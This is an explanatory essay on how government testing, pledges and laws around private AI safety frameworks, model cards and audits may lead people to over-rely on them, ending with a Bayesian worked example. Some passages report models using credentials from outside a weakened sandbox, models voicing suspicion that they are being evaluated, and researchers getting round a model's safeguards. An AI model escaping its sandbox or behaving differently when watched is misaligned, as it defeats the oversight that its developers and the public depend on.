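# Public Reliance on Government Endorsement of Private AI Safety Frameworks, Audits and Model Cards

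## Private AI safety documents and the people who rely on them

The companies that develop the most capable AI models publish documents about the dangers those models could pose and how they try to reduce them. Each developer writes its own safety framework, a policy on which severe risks it will test for and what it will do if a model reaches set danger levels. With a major release it also writes a model card, which covers the model's uses, limits and test results. Some developers invite an outside organisation to conduct an audit, which examines whether a model or the company meets stated criteria. Governments don't write these documents, but they increasingly welcome the frameworks, test some of the models and, in a few places, require companies to publish such documents. This official involvement may lead people to rely on the documents more than the government's own checking justifies.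 That risk depends partly on what the documents contain and how much of it an outsider can verify.

### Safety frameworks

Several AI companies began publishing safety frameworks in September 2023. Sixteen companies agreed to do so at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, and four more joined later. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a Californian nonprofit that assesses the risks of AI models. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies that had published a framework by December 2025, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. The frameworks usually follow if-then logic. Ideally, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a developer sets a measurable danger threshold and decides how strong the safeguards must be at that point. If a model reaches the threshold and the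 safeguards fall short, the developer pauses until they are strong enough.

Real frameworks are looser than that. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) as voluntary. Version 3.4, which took effect on July 8, centres on a table of capabilities that would call for stronger safeguards. One is giving people with basic technical training significant help in making biological weapons. Another is automating research, which Anthropic will treat as achieved if its models could replace its entire research staff at competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is probably the cause. For each capability, Anthropic lists what it plans to do itself and, separately, what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide recommendations "unilaterally", because if careful developers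 stopped and others carried on, the least careful would set the pace.

A reader can check the wording of such a policy and compare it with earlier versions, which Anthropic logs, but cannot as easily check whether a model has crossed a line. Under the policy, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. Its own experts draft the report, and the chief executive and one other officer decide whether the assessment is good enough. The public version may leave out trade secrets and other sensitive material, though the company acknowledges each omission. Outside review is compulsory if Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body in its governance structure, asks for it. Otherwise, it is compulsory only if Anthropic has concluded that a model crossed the automated-research line and someone in its leadership judges the redactions too heavy for the public to assess that conclusion.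 At least 200 employees see the full report, and staff can report breaches anonymously, but the public cannot observe these internal checks.

Even the wording of these frameworks is open to dispute. Stelling and colleagues, who graded twelve frameworks, found that most developers use phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps such as pausing development. In its framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings a material increase in performance. In February 2026, Google released an update to its Deep Think mode that scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. When asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations, a spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro model. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* covers this case and a similar one, and notes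 that no independent body exists to settle such disputes before a model ships.

### Model cards

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card in 2019 as a short document to accompany a trained model, stating its intended uses and measured performance, including how well it worked for different groups of people. A 2025 newsletter post, *The Claude 4 System Card is a Wild Read*, compares the original idea to a nutrition label on food and complains that competition has since changed it. Developers of the leading models now keep quiet about architecture and write mostly about safety testing. They also write much longer documents, which they often call system cards because each covers a whole product.

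Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), dated September 1, covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same underlying model with two levels of safeguards. Fable, the version for general use, will not perform certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. A customer reading a test result therefore has to work out which configuration it describes.

The successor, version 5.2, came out in November. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic put the model through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, where most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, against 39% for Mythos 5. This may well be a large improvement, but someone without the scenarios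 cannot repeat the test. A deeper problem, which Anthropic's candour does not solve, is that the new models were more likely than any other recent Claude model to voice suspicion that they were being evaluated. Anthropic itself says this makes their behaviour in real settings harder to predict.

Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI expanded the card's section on alignment, meaning whether the model behaves as its developers intend. In the change log, OpenAI now warns that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". The caveat is fair, but a customer who reads only the headline results would miss it.

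Turning results into a conclusion also takes judgement. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, agreed with most of the November card, including (tentatively) that the risk from misaligned behaviour was low. Mowshowitz objected to Anthropic's decision that the model had not crossed its threshold for speeding up AI research. Days earlier, METR had estimated that AI was accelerating research inside the company by a factor of about 1.9, but that estimate concerned a different internal model, so it does not settle whether this one crossed the threshold. Still, Mowshowitz's broader complaint is hard to dismiss, namely that Anthropic gathers a great deal of data and then decides by "vibes", without stating in advance what number would have crossed the threshold.

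### Audits

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) define a full audit as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, with deep access to non-public information. They want auditors to examine the whole company, including how it uses models internally and makes safety decisions. They judge that even the best assessments at the start of 2026 fell short of standards in other industries. That January, Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, founded an institute to press for such audits, on the principle that AI companies should not assess their own work (Fortune, 2026).

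Access has since improved, at least in places. In the assessment behind METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, Anthropic shared a private version of its August risk report and extensive internal data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, and also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

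Two other METR reviews of the same company's reports went differently. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Among other faults, Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one. METR still accepted the conclusion because of evidence from elsewhere. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) followed in October and covered the August report. The reviewers call their work relatively lightweight because they had only the company's internal report to go on. Anthropic had the right to veto publication, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. All three count as external review by METR, so someone who hears only that METR reviewed Anthropic's report can't tell which kind took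 place.

The deepest access creates a different problem, because the auditor sees evidence it cannot publish. Alongside the November review, METR published a study of how fast Anthropic's research was speeding up. Its best guess was that about 80% of the speed-up came from the company's use of its own AI. Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind that figure. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that METR admitted readers must rely on its judgement more than would be ideal. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted in a post reproduced by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the redactions make METR's work harder for others to check, but defended them by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and would help others go faster.

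Developers mostly choose their own evaluators and sometimes pay them. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, says developers may bring in outside assessors when, and in as much depth as, seems most likely to produce meaningful results. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, would place evaluators inside the company. Anthropic will fund the work directly but thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Anthropic and Accenture already ran a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 researchers signed a letter asking that evaluators have no other significant commercial business with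 the companies they assess. METR takes no money from AI companies or their executives, but says on its site that it accepts free use of their models. Critics have questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's staff and investors.

Terms of access vary as well. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers at Anthropic. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. Six METR employees are in the highest tier, which gives them access to internal systems much like that of Anthropic's own risk assessors but excludes customer data and model architecture. Under these terms, Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly dispute.

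### What it means to rely on them

The general public is one of two groups with reason to care about private AI safety documents. Suppose a woman is deciding whether to let an AI agent read her email and pay her bills. She will almost certainly never open a system card, but she may have seen a news story mentioning that outside experts, some from a government institute, tested the model before release. If she gives the agent her bank login without setting a spending limit because of that story, she is relying on the testing.

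The other group consists of downstream deployers, organisations that build another company's AI model into their own product or work. A small software firm, for example, might build a tool for pharmacists on Claude Fable 5.2. On its product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic assures customers that it extensively tests its models and refers them to the system card for safety results. The firm could spend three weeks testing the model on questions about drug doses, or it could put the system card in its compliance file and launch. The card would be a poor substitute for that testing, because a low rate of sandbox escapes is almost no evidence of how well the model answers questions about doses. Deployers have some leverage that the woman with the bank login lacks. The Decoder reports the idea that business customers and insurers could push developers towards outside audits by requiring them,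 even without a government mandate.

In both stories, trust is a belief, for instance that the model is safe or that the testers did their job, while reliance is something a person does or a check they skip. The two often go together, but the software firm may doubt the system card and still skip its own tests because the launch date is close. The woman may trust the testers completely and still set a spending limit out of habit. A survey that finds high trust in a tested model therefore doesn't show whether anyone has dropped a precaution.

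Relying on other people's checks can be reasonable. Nobody can personally check the brakes on every bus, and the readers of METR's redacted study could not redo eleven weeks of work inside Anthropic. Reliance becomes a problem when the check did not happen or was much less thorough than people suppose.

### The argument about government endorsement

The most relevant public bodies here are CAISSI, UK AISI and the EU AI Office. CAISSI is the US government's AI testing centre at the National Institute of Standards and Technology. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025 and CAISI until autumn 2026. UK AISI is the British government's AI Security Institute, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. It was one of three outside organisations that tested the model behind Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before release. The EU AI Office receives safety frameworks from developers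 that have signed the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act.

The worry about such bodies, and about ministers and legislators who praise or require private safety documents, comes down to four premises.

1. Official involvement often contains little scrutiny. Scrutiny here means what a government actually examined, how well, and whether the result could have been negative.
2. People read official involvement as scrutiny.
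3. That reading changes what they do. They drop precautions, skip tests or stop asking for stronger rules.
4. Developers gain from the association whether or not their models are safer.

If the first three hold, people rely on private safety documents more than they should, partly because of official involvement. But any one of them could be false. Government testers may look harder than outsiders realise, in which case people are right to take an official test seriously. People may be too cynical about governments or AI companies to read much into an official's praise. Or they may feel reassured but behave as before, like the woman who sets a spending limit regardless.

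People could rely too much on a government endorsement even if it brought the developer no benefit. But if developers gain from being seen with a government, and gain just as much when the government examines very little, they have a reason to seek the kind of involvement that requires the least of them. One objection is that a developer with something to hide would avoid government testers. If that were generally true, the public could learn something about a company's safety from its participation alone, even when the test was slight.

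## Official endorsement and the scrutiny behind it

Official endorsement means any public act by which a government associates itself with a private safety document, audit or model. A president who signs a pledge alongside chief executives endorses the pledge. An agency that announces it has tested a model endorses the model to some degree, even if it takes no view on whether the model is safe. Officials might not call the second act an endorsement, but most people learn of either act from one line in a news story, which rarely covers how much anyone examined.

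Four questions help to tell such acts apart: what the government examined, who did the examining, whether the result could have been negative, and whether anyone published it. American car safety testing does well on all four. The Associated Press explains in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration runs cars into walls with crash-test dummies inside, and that government researchers analyse the data and share it with the public. Buyers can therefore find out if a car did badly.

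Endorsements of AI companies come in seven main forms, which run roughly from least scrutiny to most:

| Form of endorsement | What the government examines by that act alone | Can the company fail? |
|---|---|---|
| Welcoming a pledge | At most the wording | No |
| Listing signatories | Whether the company signed | Only by not signing |
| Agreeing to test | Nothing yet | No |
| Testing a model | The model, on the risks the testers chose | Only if the testers have a standard to fail it against |
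| Requiring publication | Whether the document exists, and its contents if an official reads it | Yes, for a missing or false document, but seldom for a weak one |
| Requiring an audit | The auditor's findings, if an official reads them | Yes, if the auditor is free to reach a bad verdict and someone acts on it |
| Approving release | Whatever the approving official asked to see | Yes |

The order is only rough, because a government can have the power to compel a company without examining it. A skilled agency that tests a model by invitation may learn far more about it than a state that requires the developer to post a document online but never reads it.

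### Pledges

In July 2023, seven AI companies made voluntary commitments at the Biden White House, including promises to test models with outside experts before release and to report publicly on what the models could and couldn't do. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple signed the following July. The White House said in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024) that Apple's signature further cemented the commitments as "cornerstones of responsible AI innovation".

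Governments had even less to examine when companies made the Seoul commitments in May 2024, because most of the safety frameworks did not exist yet. The companies promised to publish them before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to hold back any model whose severe risks they couldn't keep below thresholds they would set themselves. The British government listed the companies on its website. Readers could tell from the list who had made the promises, but not whether the frameworks would be good or whether the companies would keep their word.

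President Trump himself signed the latest pledge, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, on September 29, 2026, with leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new official term for AI, which Trump ordered agencies to adopt the same day. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* reproduces most of the one-page text. Each company promises four layers of controls and audits. It will monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, especially around cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and will make sure they don't hack into other systems. An internal team will check that those controls work, and so will an independent outside auditor or evaluator. An independent committee of the company's board will receive all the reports and see that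 problems get fixed.

None of the four layers includes a government official. The company builds the controls and staffs the internal team, and its own directors read the results. The signatories did not agree on a government-appointed auditor or a single testing method, as Business Standard points out in *US AI accord*, so in practice each company has to find its own. The outside evaluator answers the fairly narrow question of whether the controls are "operating as intended", so a company with weak controls would pass if they worked as it meant them to. None of the four layers includes a promise to publish the evaluator's findings, and by November the administration had not explained how it would monitor the companies, according to the Associated Press.

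In a post on X dated September 30, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, nevertheless called it a significant step that every major American lab had committed to the Accord's controls, audits and reviews, and wrote that this "should give people more confidence" that the labs' technology will work as intended. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) reports that the idea for the Accord came out of a conversation involving Zuckerberg, who according to one source had begun thinking about it at a state dinner the week before. Zuckerberg thus helped devise a promise that the president put his name to within about a week, and then cited it publicly as a reason for confidence. This is very close to the pattern that worries critics of endorsement, though it doesn't show that anyone became more confident.

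Participants disagreed about the Accord's significance. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters it was only "a start", while the Trump adviser David Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for AI safety. Basu (2026), who collected these remarks in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reads the Accord as making self-regulation Washington's official answer to a series of alarming safety failures. Amodei's description seems the most accurate, because a board committee that reads a frank auditor's report could catch a real problem, and the signatories accept in the text that it may make sense to turn these steps into law later.

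The list of signatures does not reliably show which companies the government tests. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Microsoft had nevertheless agreed in May to let the government test its models. Meta and Nvidia signed the Accord but had no testing agreements in May.

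### Testing by CAISSI and UK AISI

Those testing agreements are with CAISSI, which was still called CAISI when it announced new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. It had also renegotiated its earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, so five developers now take part.

Signing agreements with three more companies did not itself involve evaluating any models, but the centre had already done such work. NIST reports in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models. Developers often provide versions with safeguards reduced or removed so that testers can see what the models are capable of. Experts from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. Very few private evaluators could do all of this.

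CAISSI has a limited remit. According to NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre will evaluate capabilities that may threaten national security and focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". A model that gives bad medical advice or deletes a customer's files mostly falls outside that remit. The centre also works on the industry's behalf. It is the companies' main point of contact in the federal government and is supposed to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. An agency can test honestly while promoting the industry it tests, but people who hear that "the government" tested a model probably don't realise that the tester also has a promotional role.

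It is also unclear what would count as failing. NIST mentions no pass mark in its announcement and describes the agreements as "driving voluntary product improvements". A developer whose model does badly can fix the fault, postpone the launch or go ahead anyway. The public can't expect to hear about it either. The Congressional Research Service, in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), notes that the earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about testing. Forty evaluations are good evidence that the centre has experience, but they are no evidence about any particular model, because a reader can't tell which of them went badly.

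The centre's position has weakened since May. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press. In April one director lost the job within days of getting it, the next resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST is now filling in. In August members of Congress began asking why the centre had stopped making its reports public. Two former officials told the AP that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear this could lead to altered or muted findings, while others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money.

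Even a well-funded tester would have trouble with AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. Sayash Kapoor, an AI researcher, told the Associated Press that testers using older methods look only at the final answer. If the task is to book a flight, they check that the booking exists and may miss a serious mistake the agent made along the way. "Tested by the government" can therefore mean anything from a quick check of outcomes to weeks of reading what the agent did at each step.

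Britain's AI Safety Institute (UK AISI) has been unusually clear about the limits of its tests. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the paper with which the government introduced it in November 2023, stated that its evaluations were not meant to designate any system as "safe" and that the institute would not be responsible for companies' release decisions. UK AISI is not a regulator. It looks for dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards and tells the developer and the government what it finds, but the developer decides whether to release the system.

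UK AISI publishes some of what it finds. On December 1, 2026, it reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had solved Zero Energy, its hardest simulated cyberattack, in which the model has to break into the network of a fictional research company. Staff had spent five months building the test, and GPT-6.2 Astra completed it in just over five hours. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test* also reports the institute's caveats. The simulated network had no human defenders, the models ran without their usual safeguards, and the institute thinks they can probably do more than it has disclosed. These details show readers what the institute examined and under what conditions. Publishing the result is also some evidence that UK AISI is willing to release plainly unwelcome news.

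### Executive Order 14409 and the June restrictions

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which set up another channel for testing, focused on cyberattacks. Officials were to develop a classified benchmark of hacking ability, which the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses to decide whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". The developer of such a model may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. News reports usually describe this, not quite accurately, as 30 days before public release.

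A model can't fail this assessment, even though it sounds like an inspection. A high score means that the model is powerful, so the government gets to look at it early. Officials may well warn the developer about what they find, but the order gives them no power to stop a release because of those findings. Section 3 expressly rules out using the order to create mandatory licensing or preclearance.

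The Congressional Research Service says a possible benefit is finding vulnerabilities and ways to abuse a model earlier. It also sees gaps if big developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow or 30 days is too short. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA director both sets the threshold and judges whether a model meets it, so no qualified outsider is in a position to catch a mistake. There are also no public criteria for who qualifies as a trusted partner. Liu proposes federally funded research centres as assessors because they already hold the clearances and don't depend on developers' money.

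Within ten days the government used different powers to do what the order says it does not authorise. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Mythos, the version with fewer safeguards, went only to selected partners for defensive security work. On June 12 the government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic could not check its customers' nationality in real time, so it switched both off for everybody. The government acted because of a report in which Amazon researchers got round Fable's safeguards and had the model find software vulnerabilities. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the government did not publish the export control directive, and according to Anthropic the letter gave no details of the security concern.

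Three days after Fable 5 launched, the US government, which had helped test the model before launch, forced it offline. This was awkward for anyone who had taken comfort from that testing. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic pointed out that the US government, UK AISI, private organisations and its own staff had together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, meaning a trick that unlocks a whole range of forbidden behaviour.

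The evidence points more towards an overreaction than towards testers missing something important. In one case Fable had written code to exploit a vulnerability, and when Anthropic gave the same task to eight other models, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, all eight managed it. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that finding. But Alex Stamos, a security expert at Stanford who reviewed an analysis of the Amazon research, also found no risk beyond those of other public models, according to an Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times, *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*. Either way, it was true in the same week that the government had tested Fable and that it had shut Fable down, and customers could learn little about the model's safety from either fact.

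Approval then came in stages. On June 26 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote to Anthropic that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that the approval covered more than 100 American institutions. On the same day OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to only about 20 customers, all approved by the administration. OpenAI did not name them. It limited the release at the government's request but said it did not think such a process should become the long-term default. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the government lifted the remaining controls on June 30 and that Lutnick confirmed this on X.

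Of the official acts described so far, Lutnick's letter comes closest to an approval of release, and it could have gone the other way, because the answer had been no for two weeks. But it was narrower than the words "appropriate safeguards" suggest. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the department had evaluated "diversion risks", which in export control are the risks that something reaches people who were not supposed to have it. Semafor had reported that officials worried about partners with links to China. Whether a named American bank can keep Mythos out of the wrong hands is a sensible question, but it has little to do with whether the model gives the bank good answers, or with whether Fable, which the letter did not mention, was fit for the general public.

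### The unpublished testing framework

Executive Order 14409 gave officials until August 1 to design the voluntary framework under which developers would submit their models. A White House official confirmed that they had met the deadline but gave no details, CBS News reported in *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it.

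The White House framework for testing AI models was still secret in September. CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that neither the administration nor the companies have to release the results of a review, or even reveal that one took place. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, volunteered that the company had submitted its new Astra model and that the process had been "productive". That could mean the review found no faults, or that it found many and OpenAI was glad to learn of them. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties group, wrote to the White House urging it to release the framework.

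Another nonprofit, the Protect Democracy Project, sued under the Freedom of Information Act and obtained 132 pages. Marcus (2026), who was given a copy, wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that the framework had been revealed only "very partly". According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, the administration declined in a later letter to produce key documents, despite its September agreement with the nonprofit.

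Three of the four questions have no public answer. The order names the agencies, so the public knows roughly who the examiners are, but not what they look at beyond hacking ability, what standard they apply or what they have found. The reviews may be excellent, but nobody outside can tell whether they are. A customer who reads that Astra went through a review learns only that it happened.

### Duties in law

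Legislators have instead required companies to publish documents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish a report when they release a new frontier model. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days and send the same office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

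A company can violate SB 53 by publishing nothing, breaking its own rules or making false statements about catastrophic risk. An undemanding framework is less likely to break the law, because the developer sets its own thresholds. No official has to approve the framework before it is published. Filings to the state go to the Office of Emergency Services, which is better known for responding to wildfires and earthquakes. Such a framework can accurately be described as "published as California law requires", but some people might take that to mean "approved by California".

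New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027 and follows a similar plan. The state has opened registration for large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, according to *New York RAISE Act* (2026) in the trade publication The Paypers. These developers will have 72 hours to report a critical incident. New York is also creating an office within its Department of Financial Services to oversee them and review their filings.

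The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes Illinois's SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The law's publication duties come first, and the audits begin in 2028. An audit adds a second judgement to the developer's own, but somebody then has to check the auditor. In financial auditing, a public oversight board inspects the work of firms that audit companies listed on American stock exchanges. AI auditing has no established equivalent. Until it does, an official who receives a favourable audit report will rely on the auditor much as everyone else does, and the state's audit requirement could lend authority to work that no state employee has examined.

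Companies choose whether to sign the European Union's Code of Practice, but the AI Act binds developers of the most capable general-purpose models whether they sign or not. The code gives signatories a recognised way to show that they comply with the Act. Under its safety and security chapter, they send the EU AI Office their safety framework and a report on each new model, and the public may get a summary. They must also bring in independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one they have already shown to be safe enough or they have searched for qualified evaluators without finding any.

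Since August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself and impose fines. On paper this is the most thorough of the four arrangements, because a specialist body receives the documents and can act on them. But the Office does not have to approve a framework before the developer releases a model. A company's name on the list of signatories shows that it chose this route to compliance, and outsiders cannot easily find out how closely the Office has read its file.

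### Hard cases

Suppose a technology minister joins a company on stage as it launches a new model, and tells the audience that the country is proud to be its home. The minister has publicly associated the government with a model, so this is an endorsement, although there is no scrutiny behind it whatsoever. If the same minister cuts the ribbon at the company's new office and talks about jobs, the government has associated itself with an investment. The line between the two depends on what the minister is there to present, and an audience may not draw it at all. (A ministry that buys the model for its own staff is in another position again, since it may have tested the thing for its own purposes.)

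A test with a secret result is harder to classify. If nobody ever mentions the test, there is no public act and so no endorsement, however thorough the testers were. The case is different if the company talks about the test, as Altman did when he described the Astra review as productive. The public then knew of some official involvement, but only from the company that stood to gain.

Anthropic went further when Fable 5 returned. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company announced that CAISI researchers had tested both its old and its new safeguards "and agree that they are extraordinarily strong". This is a developer's claim that the government endorsed its safeguards, and it becomes an endorsement only if the government repeats or confirms it in public. The claim deserves some weight, because a company that had just spent two weeks negotiating its way out of export controls would be foolish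 to misquote the Commerce Department's own testers. But readers could not find out how many attacks the researchers tried, or which ones worked. And if the researchers thought even the old safeguards were extraordinarily strong, that suggests the government's decision to shut down the product did not rest on their opinion.

In the third hard case, someone cites a real test as covering more than it did. CAISI reportedly praised safeguards meant to stop a model from helping with cyberattacks. The firm with the tool for pharmacists could quote that praise accurately on its website, and its customers might reasonably take it to mean that the government had found the underlying model safe. The endorsement and the scrutiny are both genuine, but they don't address what the customers want to know.

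This mistake is easier to make with cyber tests than with most others, because a "pass" can be reassuring or worrying. When UK AISI tests how well safeguards resist attack, a good result is reassuring. When it runs a model through Zero Energy with the safeguards off, the model succeeds by breaking into a company's network. A headline saying that a model had passed Britain's hardest cybersecurity test would be accurate, but someone skimming it could easily conclude the opposite of what the testers meant.

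### The case for voluntary testing

Governments still have good reason to test models by agreement, because they have expertise that developers lack. Intelligence agencies know how real attackers work, and they hold classified information about weapons that no private evaluator could lawfully see. Chris Fall, CAISI's director in May, argued in the centre's announcement that independent and rigorous measurement is essential to understanding what advanced AI means for national security.

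Agreements also give testers access that might be hard to compel. Developers give CAISI unreleased models with the safeguards removed. After the June dispute, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, technical staff to work with the evaluators, and computing power for the evaluators' research. A company that expected every result to be published might offer much less, and CAISI, with a budget of $10 million, could not easily replace what it lost.

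Perhaps the best argument for testing models before release is that faults can be fixed before they reach the public. NIST says its agreements lead to product improvements but gives no examples in its announcement. The best-documented fix came after release, when Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The classifier blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time, but it also causes Fable to refuse more harmless coding requests.

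These are good reasons to test, but they aren't reasons for the public to read much into an announcement that testing took place. If CAISSI finds a flaw and the developer fixes it, customers are safer whether or not they hear about it. American practice is also more secretive than it needs to be. A detailed account of how testers got a model to attack a network would help criminals, but it would help them very little to know the date of the test, the risks it covered, whether the safeguards were on and whether the developer changed anything afterwards. UK AISI disclosed several of these facts about GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI continued to submit its models.

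The main weakness of voluntary testing is that it depends on the company's willingness to take part. A developer may withdraw, or submit one model and not the next, and under the US framework neither side has to tell anyone. On the day it took Fable offline, Anthropic objected to the government's order but wrote that officials should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent, fair statutory process "grounded in technical facts".

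## How much reliance an endorsement justifies

People can rely on an endorsement too much only if relying on it less would have been right. Anyone who knows what scrutiny took place can estimate the right amount with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence. The formula has three inputs: how likely the reader thought the model was to be sound before hearing of the endorsement, how often sound models receive such an endorsement, and how often flawed ones do. "Sound" here means good enough for the reader's intended use.

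Warranted reliance is how much a careful person would rely on an endorsement after using Bayes' rule to update their beliefs on the scrutiny that actually happened. Excess reliance is anything beyond that, such as skipping a check that would be safe to skip only if the scrutiny had been better.

### A worked example

Take an invented case. A reader thinks a model is sound with probability 0.80, and then a government body tests it. The test is decent but far from perfect: 95% of sound models pass, and so do 50% of flawed ones. Out of 1,000 models like this one, 800 are sound and 760 of those pass, while 200 are flawed and 100 of those pass. So 860 models pass in all, and 760 of them are sound:

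P(sound | pass) = (0.80 × 0.95) / (0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.50) = 0.76 / 0.86 ≈ 0.88

A pass therefore justifies a belief of 0.88. The risk of a flaw has fallen from 20% to 11.6%, which is a real improvement.

A second reader starts from the same 0.80 and hears the same news, but assumes that only 5% of flawed models get through. The same calculation now gives 0.76 / 0.77, or about 0.99. This reader puts the remaining risk at 1.3% when it is actually 11.6%, about nine times as high. The news was true and the arithmetic is correct, but the reader overestimated how hard the test was to pass.

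A pledge that any developer can sign is a simpler case. If developers of flawed models are as likely to sign as other developers, a signature leaves the figure at 0.80, regardless of how much publicity the signing receives.

| What lies behind the endorsement | Sound models that get it | Flawed models that get it | Justified belief | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pledge anyone can sign | 100% | 100% | 0.80 | 20% |
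| The test in the example | 95% | 50% | 0.88 | 11.6% |
| The test the second reader imagines | 95% | 5% | 0.99 | 1.3% |

News that a test took place, without the result, is also worth nothing by itself. In the example 140 models fail, 40 of them sound, and someone who doesn't know which group a model fell into is back at 800 sound models in 1,000. (If developers tend to repair or hold back models that fail, then the fact that a model reached the market is mild evidence in its favour.)

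Bayes' rule is a test of how far people move from their starting estimate, not of the estimate itself. A sceptic who starts at 0.40 should reach only 0.56 after the same pass. A sceptic who reached 0.80 would be relying too much on the endorsement, even though 0.80 is lower than the first reader's figure.

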